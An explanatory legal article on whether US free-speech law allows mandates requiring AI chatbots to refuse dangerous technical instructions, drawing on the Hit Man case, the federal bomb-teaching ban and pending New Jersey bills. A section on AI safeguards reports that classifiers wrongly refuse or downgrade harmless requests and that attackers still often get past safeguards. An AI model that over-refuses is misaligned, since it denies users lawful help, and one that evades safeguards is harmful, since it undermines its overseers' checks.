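# Legal limits on requiring AI systems to refuse dangerous technical instructions

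## The question and the free-speech rules it turns on

Companies that run AI chatbots train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making explosives or biological weapons. Legislators have begun to consider making such refusals compulsory. A refusal mandate is a law that requires an AI system, or the company behind it, to withhold certain kinds of answers.

In the United States, a law requiring AI systems to refuse requests for dangerous technical instructions raises a constitutional problem that a company's own refusal policy does not. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and with few exceptions it binds only government. The Congressional Research Service, the research office of Congress, applied this distinction to social media in *Terrorism, Violent Extremism, and the Internet* (2019). Platforms may use their terms of service to ban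 posts that promote terrorism, but a statute banning the same posts would probably be a content-based restriction. The Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) also counts prosecutions and informal policies as government action, and notes that officials may not coerce a private company into suppressing someone else's speech.

Suppose a state orders every general-purpose chatbot to refuse to give instructions for making explosives or biological weapons. Four people then ask a chatbot about explosives: a chemistry student, a novelist working on a plot, an anonymous user who gives no reason, and someone who has already announced an attack. The statute treats all four alike because it applies based on the subject of the answer, regardless of who is asking or why.

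Real bills are narrower than the imagined state statute. The New Jersey Legislature's *GAI Accountability Act* (2026), Assembly Bill 5090, would impose a civil penalty of $20,000 per violation on companies that fail to stop a generative AI platform from giving information that facilitates certain crimes, including murder and assault. The penalty applies only where a human who gave the same information would be guilty of aiding or abetting, meaning helping another person commit a crime with the state of mind the law requires. The bill exempts information available elsewhere in much the same form, and it gives a defence to companies that made reasonable efforts. The imagined statute has no such exemption or defence, and it does not require a crime. The New Jersey bill was still in committee in mid-November 2026 (Giella, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, 2026).

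### How AI systems refuse

Developers have three main kinds of safeguard, a word that covers any measure making an AI system less likely to give dangerous help.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the company's older training method, under which a model either answered in full or declined, depending on how harmful the request looked. This worked for plainly harmful requests but badly for dual-use information, which serves both lawful and harmful purposes. OpenAI's example is a question about igniting fireworks, which might come from someone planning a holiday display, a pupil with a school project or a person building a bomb. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company began to focus training on the safety of the answer instead. The training process penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards the remaining answers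 for being helpful. A model trained this way can withhold the operative details and still point the user to professional standards or a manufacturer's data. A statute requiring models to "refuse" would have to settle whether such a partial answer complies.

The second safeguard is a filter on questions and answers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests or answers in a guarded area. When a classifier detects one, a less capable model takes over the request, which is called a fallback. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. As a safety margin, the filter still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless. These are wrongful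 refusals, meaning refusals of lawful and harmless requests, or at least wrongful downgrades to a weaker model. Requests are hard to sort because legitimate and dangerous work can look the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers had to isolate toxic components of snake venom.

Finally, a company can restrict access. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as Fable 5 for the public and as Mythos 5, with some filters lifted, for a small group of vetted users. It did so because of uplift, which is how much more harm a person could cause with a source than without it. Anthropic still restricts access this way, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* is open only to organisations that pass a verification programme.

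None of these measures is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers increasingly combine trained refusal with filters on input and output, but that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. It also found fundamental limits on safeguarding and monitoring open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A statute requiring every chatbot always to refuse dangerous requests therefore demands something that no developer can now deliver. A company can come closer by refusing more borderline requests, but it will then wrongly refuse more legitimate ones. This tradeoff remains, though it is not fixed. OpenAI tracks both wrongful refusals and failures to refuse, and reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did better on each than its predecessor.

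### The order of a court's questions

A court hearing a challenge to the imagined statute would normally ask whether the law regulates speech, whether that speech falls in an unprotected category, which level of scrutiny applies, and whether the law satisfies it. The Congressional Research Service cautions that the number and order of these steps can vary. Even so, each answer narrows the questions that follow.

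In constitutional law, speech includes writing, talk, pictures and video games, as well as creating and passing on information. A law that mainly restricts conduct with no expressive element may escape First Amendment review altogether, but a law framed around conduct is still subject to review when the government applies it to someone because of a message they communicated. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as anyone's speech remains in dispute, though *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) advises policymakers to assume a high level of protection when drafting rules.

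**Is it in an unprotected category?** The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) lists the traditional examples as "obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement, and speech integral to criminal conduct". A law that restricts only such speech faces rational-basis review, the minimum standard for all legislation, which any conceivable factual justification satisfies. Dangerous instructions as such are not on the list, so the state would have to fit them into an existing category. The most plausible is speech integral to criminal conduct, which covers words that are part of carrying out a crime. The other candidate is incitement, which is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. The state has some basis for either argument when the user has announced an attack, but none when the user is the novelist. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) applies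 the same two questions to AI-generated sexual images and political misinformation, and concludes that the material is speech and that no existing exception meaningfully covers it.

If the speech is protected, the level of scrutiny depends mostly on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. Content-based laws are presumptively unconstitutional and face strict scrutiny. Content-neutral laws, such as a limit on the volume of music in a park, face intermediate scrutiny, as do laws that burden protected speech only incidentally. The imagined statute names the subjects it covers, so it looks content-based on its face.

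Giving the law a different label may not help. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, the law professor Daniel Lyons (2026) expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to rules about what chatbots may tell people, and usually to strike them down. He gives privacy, disclosure and age-check rules a fair chance of surviving the milder test. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, since settled, a mother blamed a chatbot's faulty design for her teenage son's suicide. Lyons thinks the claim was about content whatever its label, because the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words. He contrasts it with *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, where the court accepted that computer code was speech but applied intermediate scrutiny because the law concerned the code's function of defeating the copy protection on DVDs. A state defending a refusal mandate would want its law to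 resemble the one in *Corley*, but that is difficult because a chatbot's written answer to the chemistry student does nothing until a person reads it and acts.

Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and uses the least restrictive means. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The state could probably show a compelling interest, since the Supreme Court has recognised national security as one. Laws more often fail on tailoring. For instance, the state would have to explain why it could not use a narrower rule that covered the user who announces an attack but not the student. It would also need evidence that the problem is real and that the mandate would materially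 reduce it.

How much the choice of test matters is plain from *Paxton* itself. Texas required websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors to check that visitors were adults. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the material is unprotected as to children and that showing proof of age burdens adults only incidentally. Strict scrutiny, the majority wrote, does its job only if it is almost always fatal in practice. ("Almost" has some content: in 2010 the Court upheld parts of a ban on material support for terrorist groups as applied to speech.)

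A state might use the reasoning in *Paxton* to argue that bomb instructions are unprotected when an attacker receives them, and that the burden on everyone else is incidental. That argument is weaker here because the Texas law let adults see the material once they proved their age, while the hypothetical statute would give the student and the novelist no way to get an answer. A law that exempted verified users would be closer to the Texas law, but the state would still have to establish that the instructions are unprotected for some users.

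### Challenging part of a law or all of it

In an as-applied challenge, the challenger argues that the law is invalid for a particular activity, such as a company's answer to the novelist. Winning protects that activity but usually leaves the state free to enforce the law elsewhere. In a facial challenge, the challenger argues that the whole law is invalid. The Supreme Court disfavours facial challenges, partly because they can lead courts to guess how officials will enforce a law. To win one, the challenger must ordinarily show that the law has no valid applications or lacks any plainly legitimate reach.

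Free-speech law relaxes that requirement through the overbreadth doctrine, which lets a court strike down a law entirely if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it can lawfully forbid. The challenger can win even if the state could lawfully have applied the law to the challenger's own speech, because the doctrine protects people who would otherwise keep quiet. The Congressional Research Service describes two cases with opposite outcomes. In 2010 the Court struck down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty because it could cover hunting videos as well as videos of animal fights. In 2023 the Court upheld a ban on encouraging illegal immigration by reading it narrowly, to cover only conduct and speech integral to crime.

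*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) made facial challenges more laborious. Courts must now consider the full range of a law's applications, not just the typical ones, and weigh the unconstitutional ones against the rest. For the imagined statute, a court would have to determine how many of the covered requests resemble the student's and how many resemble the attacker's, and then judge the statute's validity for each kind, which it could not do from the statute's text alone.

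A separate objection, vagueness, rests mainly on the constitutional guarantee of due process. A law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In 1971 the Court struck down an ordinance against gathering on a pavement and "annoying" passers-by, because people differ in what annoys them. A law can leave some doubt in close cases without being too vague. In the imagined statute, the problem would be the word "instructions". It plainly covers a recipe, but it is unclear whether it covers a textbook explanation of why some compounds are unstable, which is the kind of answer the chemistry student wants. A challenger might also allege a prior restraint, which is an order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication.

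### What the company intended or knew

Liability often depends on the defendant's state of mind as well as what the law covers. Federal criminal law has no uniform definitions of mental states, so courts sometimes look to the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute from the American Law Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates four of the Code's mental states with a drinking glass on a crowded rooftop. The last example below extends this scene to strict liability.

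| Level | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants to cause the result | A sports fan throws a glass at a rival fan below, hoping to hit him |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result | He drops it into a crowd, sure it will hit someone, though that is not his aim |
| Recklessness | The person knows of a substantial, unjustifiable risk and takes it | He leaves it on the ledge, aware that someone may knock it off |
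| Negligence | The person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have seen | He leaves it on the ledge without thinking that it could fall |
| Strict liability | State of mind is irrelevant | A rule fines him if his glass falls, however careful he was |

In criminal law, legislatures tend to reserve strict liability for hazardous things such as explosives and toxic substances, on the theory that anyone handling them should expect regulation. It is much harder to say whether the law should treat information about explosives the same way.

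Two New Jersey bills would set different standards of liability. Assembly Bill 5090 comes close to a negligence standard because it includes a reasonable-efforts defence, but the company would have to prove its own care. The bill also draws on the law of aiding and abetting by imagining a human in the chatbot's place, but it does not specify what that human must have known or wanted. A second bill, A5607, introduced in October 2026, would treat chatbots as consumer products. Giella reported that providers could be liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care, which is strict liability.

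The imagined statute sets no required level of fault. If a court read it as strict liability, a company with the best filters available would still break the law each time a determined user got past them. The company's easiest way to protect itself would be to turn away students, novelists and anonymous users along with attackers.

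## Crime manuals in court

American courts dealt with dangerous instructions long before chatbots, usually because a reader had hurt someone and the victims sued the publisher. The result has depended largely on which category of unprotected speech the court considered. Publishers tend to win when the question is incitement, but they can lose when it is aiding and abetting, where the main issue is what they knew or intended.

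### Incitement and the delay between reading and acting

The modern incitement test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had said there might have to be "some revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform, and the Supreme Court reversed. *Providing the Recipe for Destruction* (Bakken, 2000) quotes the Court's rule that a state may forbid advocacy of law-breaking only when it amounts to incitement. The government must prove that the speaker intended to cause imminent law-breaking and that the speech was likely to cause it. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), a protester had shouted that the crowd would take the street later. The Court found that, at worst, he was advocating illegal action at some indefinite future time, which did not meet the imminence requirement.

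A manual does not easily meet this test because the reader decides whether and when to act. The killer in the *Hit Man* case, described below, ordered his manual more than thirteen months before the murders. Likelihood is also hard to show because most readers of such books never carry out the crimes in them. Even a publisher that wants its readers to commit crimes might not be guilty of incitement.

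The leading case that a publisher won on this ground, *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1987), concerned a magazine article rather than a crime manual. In 1981 *Hustler* printed an article about a potentially fatal sexual practice, and a fourteen-year-old boy died trying it. His mother and the friend who found his body sued, and after a trial on incitement alone, a jury awarded them $182,000 in total. The Fifth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, reversed the verdict in an opinion by Judge Rubin. The two-page article had warned readers of the danger at least ten times, and Rubin found that it could not fairly be read as advocacy, let alone incitement. He also doubted that the incitement test, which grew out of fears about crowds, suited written material, but he did not decide the question.

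Rubin refused the plaintiffs' request for an easier standard where non-political speech had actually caused harm. He reasoned that if negligence were enough, an article on crack use or hang-gliding could also lead to liability. It made no difference that the plaintiffs wanted damages instead of a criminal penalty, because the fear of damages can silence a publisher just as effectively. *Herceg* is strong authority against holding publishers liable for carelessness with dangerous ideas. But *Hustler* had tried to discourage its readers, so the court did not have to consider a publisher that wanted its readers to succeed at the act it described.

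### The *Hit Man* murders and the lawsuit

On 3 March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired him, hoping to inherit about $2 million that Trevor had received in a settlement for injuries that left him paralysed. Maryland courts convicted both men of murder.

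Perry owned a copy of *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a 130-page book that the Colorado publisher Paladin Enterprises released in 1983. It covers contract killing from finding a client to concealing the evidence, and it encourages readers to overcome fear and guilt. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders, pointing to more than twenty similarities between the book's advice and what Perry did.

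Paladin responded with an unusual gamble. It had little money for a defence and its insurer had denied coverage, as its lawyers later explained in the newsletter MediaLawLetter (1999). To avoid a costly investigation of the facts, it asked for an early ruling on the First Amendment alone. It therefore stipulated to much of what the families alleged, meaning that it accepted those facts for the purposes of that one motion. The Fourth Circuit's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997) reproduces the agreement, in which Paladin conceded that:

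- its marketing was intended to attract and assist criminals who wanted instructions;
- it intended and knew that criminals would use the book, on receipt, to plan and carry out murder for hire;
- it had assisted Perry in these murders.

The families, in turn, conceded that Paladin also meant to sell to novelists, police officers, criminologists and people who read about crime for entertainment. Both sides agreed that Paladin had known nothing of Perry's plan.

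The trial judge, Alexander Williams, applied *Brandenburg* and ruled for Paladin in 1996. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual*, he found that the book "merely advocates or teaches murder" without inciting or encouraging it. He also thought Maryland's aiding and abetting law did not extend to a case like this.

### Why the appeal court reversed

The Fourth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Maryland, disagreed on both points in November 1997. It began with speech integral to criminal conduct. People commit blackmail, conspiracy and perjury with words, and a legislature could hardly punish those crimes if using words were a defence. The court reasoned that the same is true of aiding and abetting.

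The court relied on earlier appeals over instructions. In *United States v. Barnett* (1982), the defendant had sold mail-order instructions for making an illegal drug to a buyer who then made it. The two had no other dealings. The Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment gave the defendant no defence as a matter of law merely because he had used the printed word. He had also sold the instructions to an undercover agent, but he could not be an aider and abettor in that sale because the agent committed no crime. Liability under *Barnett* therefore required both an illegal purpose by the seller and an actual crime by the buyer.

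In tax cases, courts distinguished criticising the law from helping people break it. In *United States v. Kelley* (1985), the speaker told a meeting how to complete false tax forms and supplied the materials, expecting his listeners to follow the advice. The Fourth Circuit called his free-speech claim frivolous. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment was irrelevant to charges where the defendant had directly helped to prepare false returns, but that the jury should have been told about his free-speech defence on charges where there was evidence that he had only attacked the tax system in general terms. *United States v. Buttorff* (1978) upheld convictions for advice given at large public gatherings, so an adviser need not know each listener personally.

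The Fourth Circuit overstated the case when it described this line of authority as uniform. Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* contrasts the tax convictions with *United States v. Dahlstrom* (1983), in which the Ninth Circuit held comparable speech protected. *Kelley* and the direct-help charges in *Freeman* are also less similar to Paladin's case than *Barnett* is, because their defendants worked more closely with the people who broke the law than Paladin did with Perry, who only ordered a book.

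The court then read *Brandenburg* as protecting the abstract teaching that violence is justified, but not instruction in how to commit it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the government would have to prove imminence whenever someone carried out an ordinary crime by speaking or writing. The judges admitted that the *Brandenburg* opinion is brief and hard to interpret. They added in a footnote that Paladin would have lost this appeal even under the incitement test, because it had conceded that killers would use the book "upon receipt".

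### What the court held and what it only suggested

The opinion is angry in tone, but its holding is narrow. The First Amendment does not bar a civil claim for aiding and abetting a crime, at least where the defendant has the specific purpose of assisting the crime and the help goes beyond abstract advocacy. The court also held that the families had enough evidence for a trial, but it did not find Paladin liable. It left the families' negligence and strict-liability claims to the trial court.

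Many of the other points people take from *Rice* are assumptions or predictions. The judges thought the First Amendment might in some contexts prevent liability where a publisher merely foresaw or knew that someone could misuse its information. They did not decide this, because Paladin had conceded that it intended to help criminals. They also assumed that news reporting could never count as aiding and abetting, although the case involved no news organisation. The undecided question about knowledge is the important one for AI companies, because a company can be practically certain that some of its millions of users are dangerous without wanting to help any of them.

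### The case without the stipulations

Reason's *Free Speech Takes a Hit*, which criticized the ruling, joked that Paladin's stipulations may have "aided and abetted" the judges who ruled against it. But the Fourth Circuit thought a jury could infer Paladin's purpose without the stipulations. It gave four grounds, which it said would be enough together, though perhaps not separately, and Paladin had an answer to each.

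| Ground | The court's evidence | Paladin's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | The book calls itself "an instruction book on murder" | The advertising and cover offered it for study or information only |
| Promotion of crime | The text glamorises killing and urges the reader on | The book was a fantasy that nobody would take seriously |
| Marketing | Readers could in practice get it only through a specialist catalogue | Major bookshop chains sold it and libraries lent it |
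| No real lawful use | The court found the suggested lawful uses implausible | Its intended readers included writers, police and crime enthusiasts |

The two sides contradicted each other about how the book was sold. At this stage the court had to read the evidence in the families' favour, and only a trial could have shown who was right. The court's discussion of what a jury could find without the stipulations is also arguably weaker as precedent, because the stipulations were enough to decide the appeal.

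Another court soon considered the same book without any stipulations. In September 1998, ten months after the *Rice* decision, a man who had ordered *Hit Man* tried to murder Bobby Joe Wilson for a share of her life insurance and assaulted her young son. In *Wilson v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Coffin (2001) let the aiding-and-abetting and conspiracy claims proceed. He adopted the Fourth Circuit's four grounds and added a fifth, that Paladin had kept selling the book after learning of its part in the Horn murders. The ruling shows that the reasoning in *Rice* can apply without the stipulations, but its support is modest because Coffin was a single trial-level judge who followed the earlier court's analysis and decided only that a jury could consider the claims.

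His rulings on the other claims bear more directly on a refusal mandate. Wilson had also sued for negligence and for selling a dangerous product. Coffin dismissed those claims because they were about the manual's content, whereas the aiding and abetting claim concerned the attacker's crime and Paladin's intent to assist it. He reasoned that claims about content alone have to meet the *Brandenburg* test. The imagined statute, which requires no crime, is also about content alone.

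### The trial that did not happen

The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998, without ruling on the merits, and the case went back to Maryland for trial. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that Paladin had told the justices it neither knew nor intended that anyone would use the book to kill, and that the book looked more like a comic than a technical manual.

Paladin now had an insurer paying for its defence and could contest the facts. Its lawyers tested their arguments on ordinary people and found that most readily believed a publisher of murder instructions had criminal intent. They therefore planned to concentrate on causation and argue that the murders would have happened without the book. Perry had committed armed robberies and shot at a police officer years before he bought it, and had spent about seven years in prison, where inmates discussed their mistakes.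 He had also ignored some of the book's most emphatic advice, registering at a motel under his own name and telephoning Horn from near the scene. Most people who heard this evidence decided the book had played no part. A few compared the book to a guide to building a patio, because someone might depart from most of the guide's instructions but never have started without the confidence it gave them.

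The defence lawyers also relied on decisions in several states holding that civil aiding and abetting requires the defendant to know of a particular person's criminal plan. Paladin had known of no such plan, so it would have won if the trial judge had accepted this reading of Maryland law.

No court ever ruled on these arguments. Paladin settled in May 1999, days before the trial, so no jury decided whether it intended the murders or whether its book contributed to them. Publishers Weekly's *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (1999) reported that the settlement was rumoured to be around $5 million and that Paladin had agreed to stop publishing the book. The Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of ‘Hit Man’ Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying* cited lawyers in the case as saying that no American book publisher had been held financially liable for a reader's crime before.

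### Negligence and the *Soldier of Fortune* advertisements

Two other murder-for-hire cases, both involving classified advertisements in *Soldier of Fortune*, a magazine for mercenaries and military enthusiasts, tested whether a publisher could be liable for carelessness. In *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc.* (Davis, 1989), a husband had used an advertisement to hire his wife's killer, and a jury awarded her son and mother $9.4 million for the magazine's negligence. The Fifth Circuit overturned the award because the advertisement was ambiguous and Texas law did not require a publisher to reject every advertisement that might conceivably lead to harm.

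In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a damages award against the magazine over an advertisement headed "Gun for Hire". Negligence was enough for liability, but only because the ad's wording would have alerted a reasonable publisher, without any investigation, to a clear and unreasonable danger to the public.

The *Braun* standard is easier for victims to meet than the purpose required in *Rice*, and a state defending a negligence-based law for chatbots would want to rely on it. But *Braun* concerned commercial advertising, which receives less constitutional protection than books or articles. The court in *Herceg* rejected negligence liability for a magazine article, and Coffin rejected it for *Hit Man* itself.

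### Novels, journalism and safety manuals

*Rice* alarmed much of the American media. According to Taylor's *A Constitutional Suicide Pact?*, the groups that supported Paladin included the National Association of Broadcasters, the Association of American Publishers and the Society of Professional Journalists. Taylor thought they were wrong to do so. In their brief, the groups warned that music, video, books and even newspaper articles would be exposed to lawsuits. Other works do overlap in content with crime manuals. As Volokh points out, a thriller may describe how to commit a crime for the sake of realism, and computer scientists publish security flaws that criminals can use.

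The Fourth Circuit answered that the intent requirement would protect these speakers. Someone who copies a crime from a film or novel misuses the work, whereas Perry had used *Hit Man* as intended. A novel or a news report also has an obvious legitimate purpose, so judges could dismiss most such suits before trial. The court limited its concern about manuals to those devoted exclusively to teaching violent acts that are always criminal. It did not address instructions for activities that are lawful in at least some circumstances, and it thought suits over those had only a remote chance of reaching a jury without strong evidence of intent.

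This answer depends on judges' willingness to end weak cases early. In the first years after *Rice*, a Louisiana appeals court relied on the decision to revive a suit over a shooting spree that the film *Natural Born Killers* had allegedly inspired. The film-makers won in 2002, after years of litigation. Paladin's lawyers warned that mainstream publishers should not be confident of being found to lack intent either, since many people see little difference between selling criminals useful information for profit and wanting them to succeed. Volokh doubted that Paladin wanted more contract killings. In a 2003 talk, recorded in the Berkman Center's *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, he suggested that it had sold about 13,000 copies, largely to fantasists and the curious, and that it had knowledge but no intent.

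Other writers wanted to extend *Rice*. Bakken argues that books and websites on making explosives also aid and abet crime and should lose protection. She lists bombers, robbers and other suspects who owned such manuals. But owning a manual does not show that it helped, as Perry's case illustrates. Her argument also does not address the limits of the decision. Murder for hire is always a crime, but people use explosives lawfully in mining and demolition. *Rice* would apply to a publisher of information about explosives only if the publisher meant to help criminals.

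### The four users

The chemistry student and the novelist are the easy cases because neither commits a crime that a company could aid or abet. Answering the student's question about unstable compounds is no more incitement than publishing a textbook, and even the families in *Rice* acknowledged lawful readers like the novelist. A state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny to block these answers.

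If the anonymous user later bombs a building, the company resembles Paladin as Volokh saw it, a supplier that knows some customers may be dangerous but not which ones. The Fourth Circuit suggested that such general knowledge might not be enough for liability, but did not decide the question. The four grounds for inferring purpose also fit an ordinary chatbot badly, because it has many lawful uses and a company that trains it to refuse dangerous requests is hardly promoting them. A company that advertised an unrestricted model to would-be bombers would face a much greater risk of liability.

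The case of a user who has announced an attack is closest to the aiding-and-abetting cases, because he has supplied the specific knowledge of a criminal plan that Paladin lacked. But it is uncertain whether a company knows what a user has typed if no employee has read it, and a company that tried to prevent the answer lacked the purpose that the court relied on in *Rice*. Incitement fits poorly even if the attack is imminent, because giving a method to someone who has already decided to act does not urge him to do it. If the police arrest him before he commits any crime, there is again nothing to aid or abet, but the imagined statute would still penalise the answer. The state would need a rule that does not depend on a completed crime to defend that penalty as a restriction on unprotected speech. The federal ban on teaching bomb-making is such a rule, though it applies only to speakers who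 intend the information to be used for a crime or know that the recipient intends to use it for one.

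## The federal ban on teaching bomb-making

Congress passed the ban, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), in 1999, after four years of argument over whether the First Amendment allowed it. Senator Dianne Feinstein first proposed it in June 1995, seven weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing. The Senate approved her amendment unanimously, but the House-Senate conference committee replaced it with a requirement that the Attorney General study the problem. In 1996 the Senate approved the ban again, and the conference committee removed it again. The Congressional Research Service, in *Bomb-Making Online*, attributes the delay partly to free-speech concerns and credits the Justice Department's study with strengthening the case for the law.

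### The Justice Department's 1997 report

The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) found that bomb-making instructions were easy to get. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. Some of the books came from specialist publishers such as Paladin, but ordinary manuals for soldiers, farmers and road engineers were just as useful to a bomber. Even *Reader's Digest* had described a murderer's pipe bombs in detail, and a suspect in a Kansas case admitted using the article to build his own.

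The Department had less evidence that instructions led to attacks. Investigators often found manuals in suspects' homes. The Department treated this as strong circumstantial evidence that the suspects had used them, but conceded that in some cases there was no firmer evidence. The link was clearer in a few cases, including that of an Oklahoma group that planned to bomb a civil rights organisation and had been working from a manual before the FBI arrested its members. But because so many sources are available, even a clear case does not show that the offender needed the one he used.

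*Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) reprints parts of the Department's constitutional analysis. The Department took much the same view of incitement and negligence as the court in *Herceg*. It concluded that a law could not punish publishers because their manuals advocated illegal bombings, or punish them for publishing lawfully obtained facts merely because misuse was foreseeable. It also said that any new statute must not restrict "the wholly legitimate publication and teaching of such information".

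The government could, however, punish people for supplying information as part of a crime, even if the crime was not imminent. The Department gave the example of someone who teaches another person in October how to cheat on tax forms due the following April. The teacher can be guilty of aiding tax fraud despite the six-month delay.

Feinstein's original wording was too broad under this analysis. It covered anyone who knew that the information "will likely be used" for a federal crime, and the publisher of any popular explosives manual might know that about its readers as a group. The Department's proposed changes would require the defendant to know that "a particular recipient" had criminal plans, and Congress took that approach in 1999.

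### The two offences

Section 842(p)(2) contains two offences. Both cover teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction (which includes biological weapons), as well as distributing information about making or using them. The offences differ in the required state of mind and, probably, in the kind of audience.

| | Paragraph (A): intent | Paragraph (B): knowledge |
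|---|---|---|
| State of mind | The speaker intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence | The speaker knows that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime |
| Audience | Anyone, including the general public | Probably only a particular person or persons |
| Example | A man posts a bomb-making guide online, hoping that strangers will use it in attacks | An instructor teaches a customer who has announced an attack, and cares only about the fee |

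The maximum sentence for either offence is 20 years in prison. Neither offence requires anyone to carry out or attempt an attack, and in this respect the statute reaches further than the law of aiding and abetting in *Barnett*. The recipient can be an undercover agent or informant, and the information need not be secret or hard to find.

The Department thought the intent offence was plainly constitutional when a teacher wants a particular student, or a small group, to commit a crime. It was less sure about a publisher who wants to help criminals in general but has no contact with them. It concluded that the government could punish such a publisher too if "intent" meant an actual, conscious purpose, but warned that prosecutors might find this very hard to prove.

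### The first prosecutions

Prosecutors have rarely used the law. In one case, Sherman Austin ran an anarchist website that hosted a guide to making explosives. He pleaded guilty to the intent offence, and in August 2003 a federal judge in Los Angeles sentenced him to a year in prison.

Rodney Coronado, an environmental activist with an earlier arson conviction, gave a talk in San Diego in 2003. An audience member asked how he had built an incendiary device, and he explained. Prosecutors charged him with intending his listeners to use the information for arson. The jury at his 2007 trial could not agree on a verdict. He later pleaded guilty and in 2008 was sentenced to a year and a day. The deadlock is consistent with the Department's warning about proof, since Coronado was speaking to a general audience and answering a question about his own past.

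Later cases have involved private exchanges with people who said they wanted to commit violence. Jarrett Smith, a soldier at Fort Riley in Kansas, gave bomb-making instructions online, including to an undercover FBI agent. He pleaded guilty to two counts of distributing such information and was sentenced in August 2020 to 30 months in prison. None of these three cases led to an appeals court ruling on whether the statute is constitutional.

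### Arthur's training session

The Fourth Circuit made that ruling on 3 December 2025, upholding the knowledge offence by two votes to one. The facts below are from Judge Agee's majority opinion in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (2025).

Christopher Arthur founded Tackleberry Solutions, which sold manuals and training for resisting a tyrannical government. One manual covered improvised explosives and warned that some of its methods "may be highly illegal". The FBI began investigating Arthur after a customer, Joshua Blessed, died in June 2020. *4th Circ. Upholds 25-Year Sentence For Bomb Instruction* (Daley, 2025) reports that Blessed, a truck driver, had shot at police in New York State and rammed their vehicles before they killed him. Agents found six of Arthur's manuals in Blessed's home, along with fourteen live pipe bombs identical to those the manuals described.

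The FBI then sent an informant, whom the court calls Buckshot. He asked Arthur for a free document and later paid for in-person training. When he arrived, he said that agents of the ATF, the federal firearms and explosives bureau, had been to his house and would probably come back, and that he wanted "to be ready". Arthur spent three hours teaching him to defend the house with explosives and remotely fired weapons, and also showed him how to make a detonator.

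FBI agents arrested Arthur at a gun show in January 2022 and found explosive devices and illegal firearms in his house. He faced one count under paragraph (B), for teaching Buckshot, and eight weapons counts. He admitted possessing the weapons. After a three-day trial, the jury took two hours to convict him on all counts. Prosecutors did not charge him over the manuals he had sold to Blessed, although Blessed had apparently built bombs from them and Buckshot never built any.

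The judge sentenced Arthur to 300 months (25 years), made up of 240 months for the teaching and a consecutive 60 months for a silencer with its serial number removed. The sentences for the other seven counts ran concurrently with the 240 months. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer sentences for terrorism-related offences. Without that increase, the recommended range would have been 168 to 210 months, but the judge said he would have imposed 300 months anyway, and the appeal court upheld the sentence.

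### Speech integral to criminal conduct

Arthur brought an overbreadth challenge, arguing that paragraph (B) might cover other people's protected speech. He did not argue that the First Amendment protected his own lesson. The court therefore had to decide whether the speech the law covers is protected. The majority held that most, if not all, of it is speech integral to criminal conduct.

The category comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A state court barred union members from picketing an ice distributor to force it into an agreement that would have broken a state law against restraint of trade, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. The Court wrote that the freedom of speech does not extend to words used as "an integral part of conduct in violation of a valid criminal statute". Courts have since applied the principle to conspiracy, solicitation, extortion, perjury,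 and aiding and abetting.

The principle becomes circular if a legislature makes it a crime to discuss explosives and then argues that any such discussion is integral to that crime. The speech must therefore serve some other crime. In *Arthur*, that other crime was the violence the recipient planned, and the judges disagreed about how closely the speech had to be connected to it.

Agee argued mainly that the teaching is necessary to the planned attack, because without it the recipient "would lack the means to commit their intended crime". He compared Arthur to someone who supplies finished explosives after learning that the buyer wants to murder federal agents. Supplying the explosives would plainly be part of the crime, and Agee saw no functional difference between that and teaching the buyer to make them.

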